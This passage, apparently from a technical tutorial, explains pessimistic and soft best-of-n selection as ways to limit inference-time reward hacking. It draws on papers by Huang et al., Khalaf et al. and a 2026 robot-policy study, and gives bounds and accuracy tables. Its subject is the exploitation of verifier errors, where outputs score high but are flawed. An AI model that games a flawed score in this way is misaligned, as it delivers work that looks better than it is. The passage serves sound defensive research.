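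If wrong answers carry a penalty, the search can order tasks in the same way. When t and f are the same for every task, an attempt is worth more on a task with a higher estimated solve rate, so the search should try the task with the highest estimate first. It should drop any task whose estimate falls below the break-even level, which was 18% in the first example.

### Pessimistic best-of-n

When a developer can't remove the bias from the score, selecting the candidate by a rule other than highest score can limit the harm from rare flaws.

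*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures a verifier's error by ε², the average squared difference between score and true quality over the generator's outputs. This average can be small even when the score of a rare output is far off. If ε² is 0.01, one output in 100 could score a full point too high while every other score is exact.

They prove that, with scores between 0 and 1, best-of-n falls short of a chosen target by at most a constant times

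C log(1/ε)/n + ε√n.

C measures how rare the target's answers are in the generator's output. If the target always submits a correct answer, sampled from the generator's correct answers, C is 1/p. The first term shrinks as the search finds more good answers, while the second grows as it finds more scoring errors. Huang and colleagues construct cases where the loss grows with n in this way.

Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, has two settings. N controls the amount of computation and β controls how cautious the selection is.

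1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find the baseline b for which the average of max(0, score − b) equals β.
3. Go through N new candidates in order, accepting each with probability max(0, score − b)/(R − b), where R is the highest possible score. Submit the first one accepted.
4. If none is accepted, submit one more candidate without checking it.

Candidates with higher scores are more likely to be selected, but the rule submits any given output at most about (R − b)/β times as often as the generator produces it. Best-of-n can make a rare flaw up to n times as frequent.

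With scores between 0 and 1 and N large enough (roughly 1/β times a logarithmic factor), the shortfall is at most a constant times

ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

This bound doesn't grow with N. Setting β to ε/√C makes all three terms equal to ε√C, and no method that uses only the generator's samples, their probabilities and the scores can improve this guarantee by more than a constant factor. But the developer has to estimate ε and C to choose this β, and the theorem doesn't give the constant, so the developer can't use it to predict accuracy on a real task. The bound also allows accuracy to fall somewhat as N grows, as long as it stays above the guaranteed level.

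Huang and colleagues compared the two rules using answers from Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over a single answer with up to 8,192 candidates.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
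| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The pessimistic rule helped most clearly with the smallest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-n did worse than submitting a single answer. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. Their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n would do nearly as well when answers are either right or wrong.

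### Softened best-of-n

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study a simpler rule called soft best-of-n. The search draws n candidates and submits candidate i, with score rᵢ, with probability

exp(λrᵢ) / (exp(λr₁) + … + exp(λrₙ)).

When the strength λ is zero, every candidate has the same chance. As λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

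The earlier search for a fast program shows how much the settings matter. Suppose the failing programs (69%) score 0, the correct ones (30%) score 0.8, and the fast but flawed ones (1%) score 1. The table shows accuracy with a very large number of candidates, from each rule's most cautious setting to its least cautious.

| β | Accuracy, pessimistic rule | λ | Accuracy, soft best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
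| 1 | 0.47 | 2 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 5 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 20 | 0.35 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 100 | 0.00 |

Ordinary best-of-n has zero accuracy in this limit, so both rules can help a great deal. But neither beats choosing at random among the passing programs, which gives an accuracy of 0.97, because speed is not evidence of correctness here.

Khalaf and colleagues choose λ with a method called HedgeTune. It needs a calibration sample in which every candidate has the verifier's score and a trusted measure of quality, perhaps from a stronger and more expensive judge. HedgeTune converts the scores to percentiles and looks for the value of λ at which percentile and true quality are uncorrelated among the candidates that the rule would submit. At that value, favouring high scores slightly more no longer improves average quality.

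The search for this point relies on a theorem that true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. The theorem assumes that verifier scores have no ties and are evenly spread between 0 and 1 after conversion to percentiles. It places no limit on how true quality varies with the score, but it appears to need one. Suppose candidates are good only if their scores fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. Best-of-n then submits a good candidate 40% of the time with one candidate, 61% with three, 5% with 50 and 99% with 5,000, so quality changes direction twice. A developer can avoid relying on the theorem by testing a range of selection strengths on the calibration sample.

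In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made a score that matched true quality except among the top 5% of 60,000 responses, where higher scores meant lower quality. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ gave about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-n. The experiment doesn't show how often real verifiers fail this way, because the researchers built the flaw into the score.

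They also trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, which they treated as ground truth, and reversed a quarter of the labels in some runs. When ordinary best-of-n declined as n grew, tuning λ kept quality at its peak. Choosing a smaller n also avoided the decline and required fewer candidates. Where higher scores from the small model always went with worse outputs, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the verifier.

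*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests softened selection on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. With 75 candidates, selecting too sharply favored candidates with overestimated scores, and selecting too softly wasted useful information. No single degree of softening was best on both measures for every type of verifier error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.
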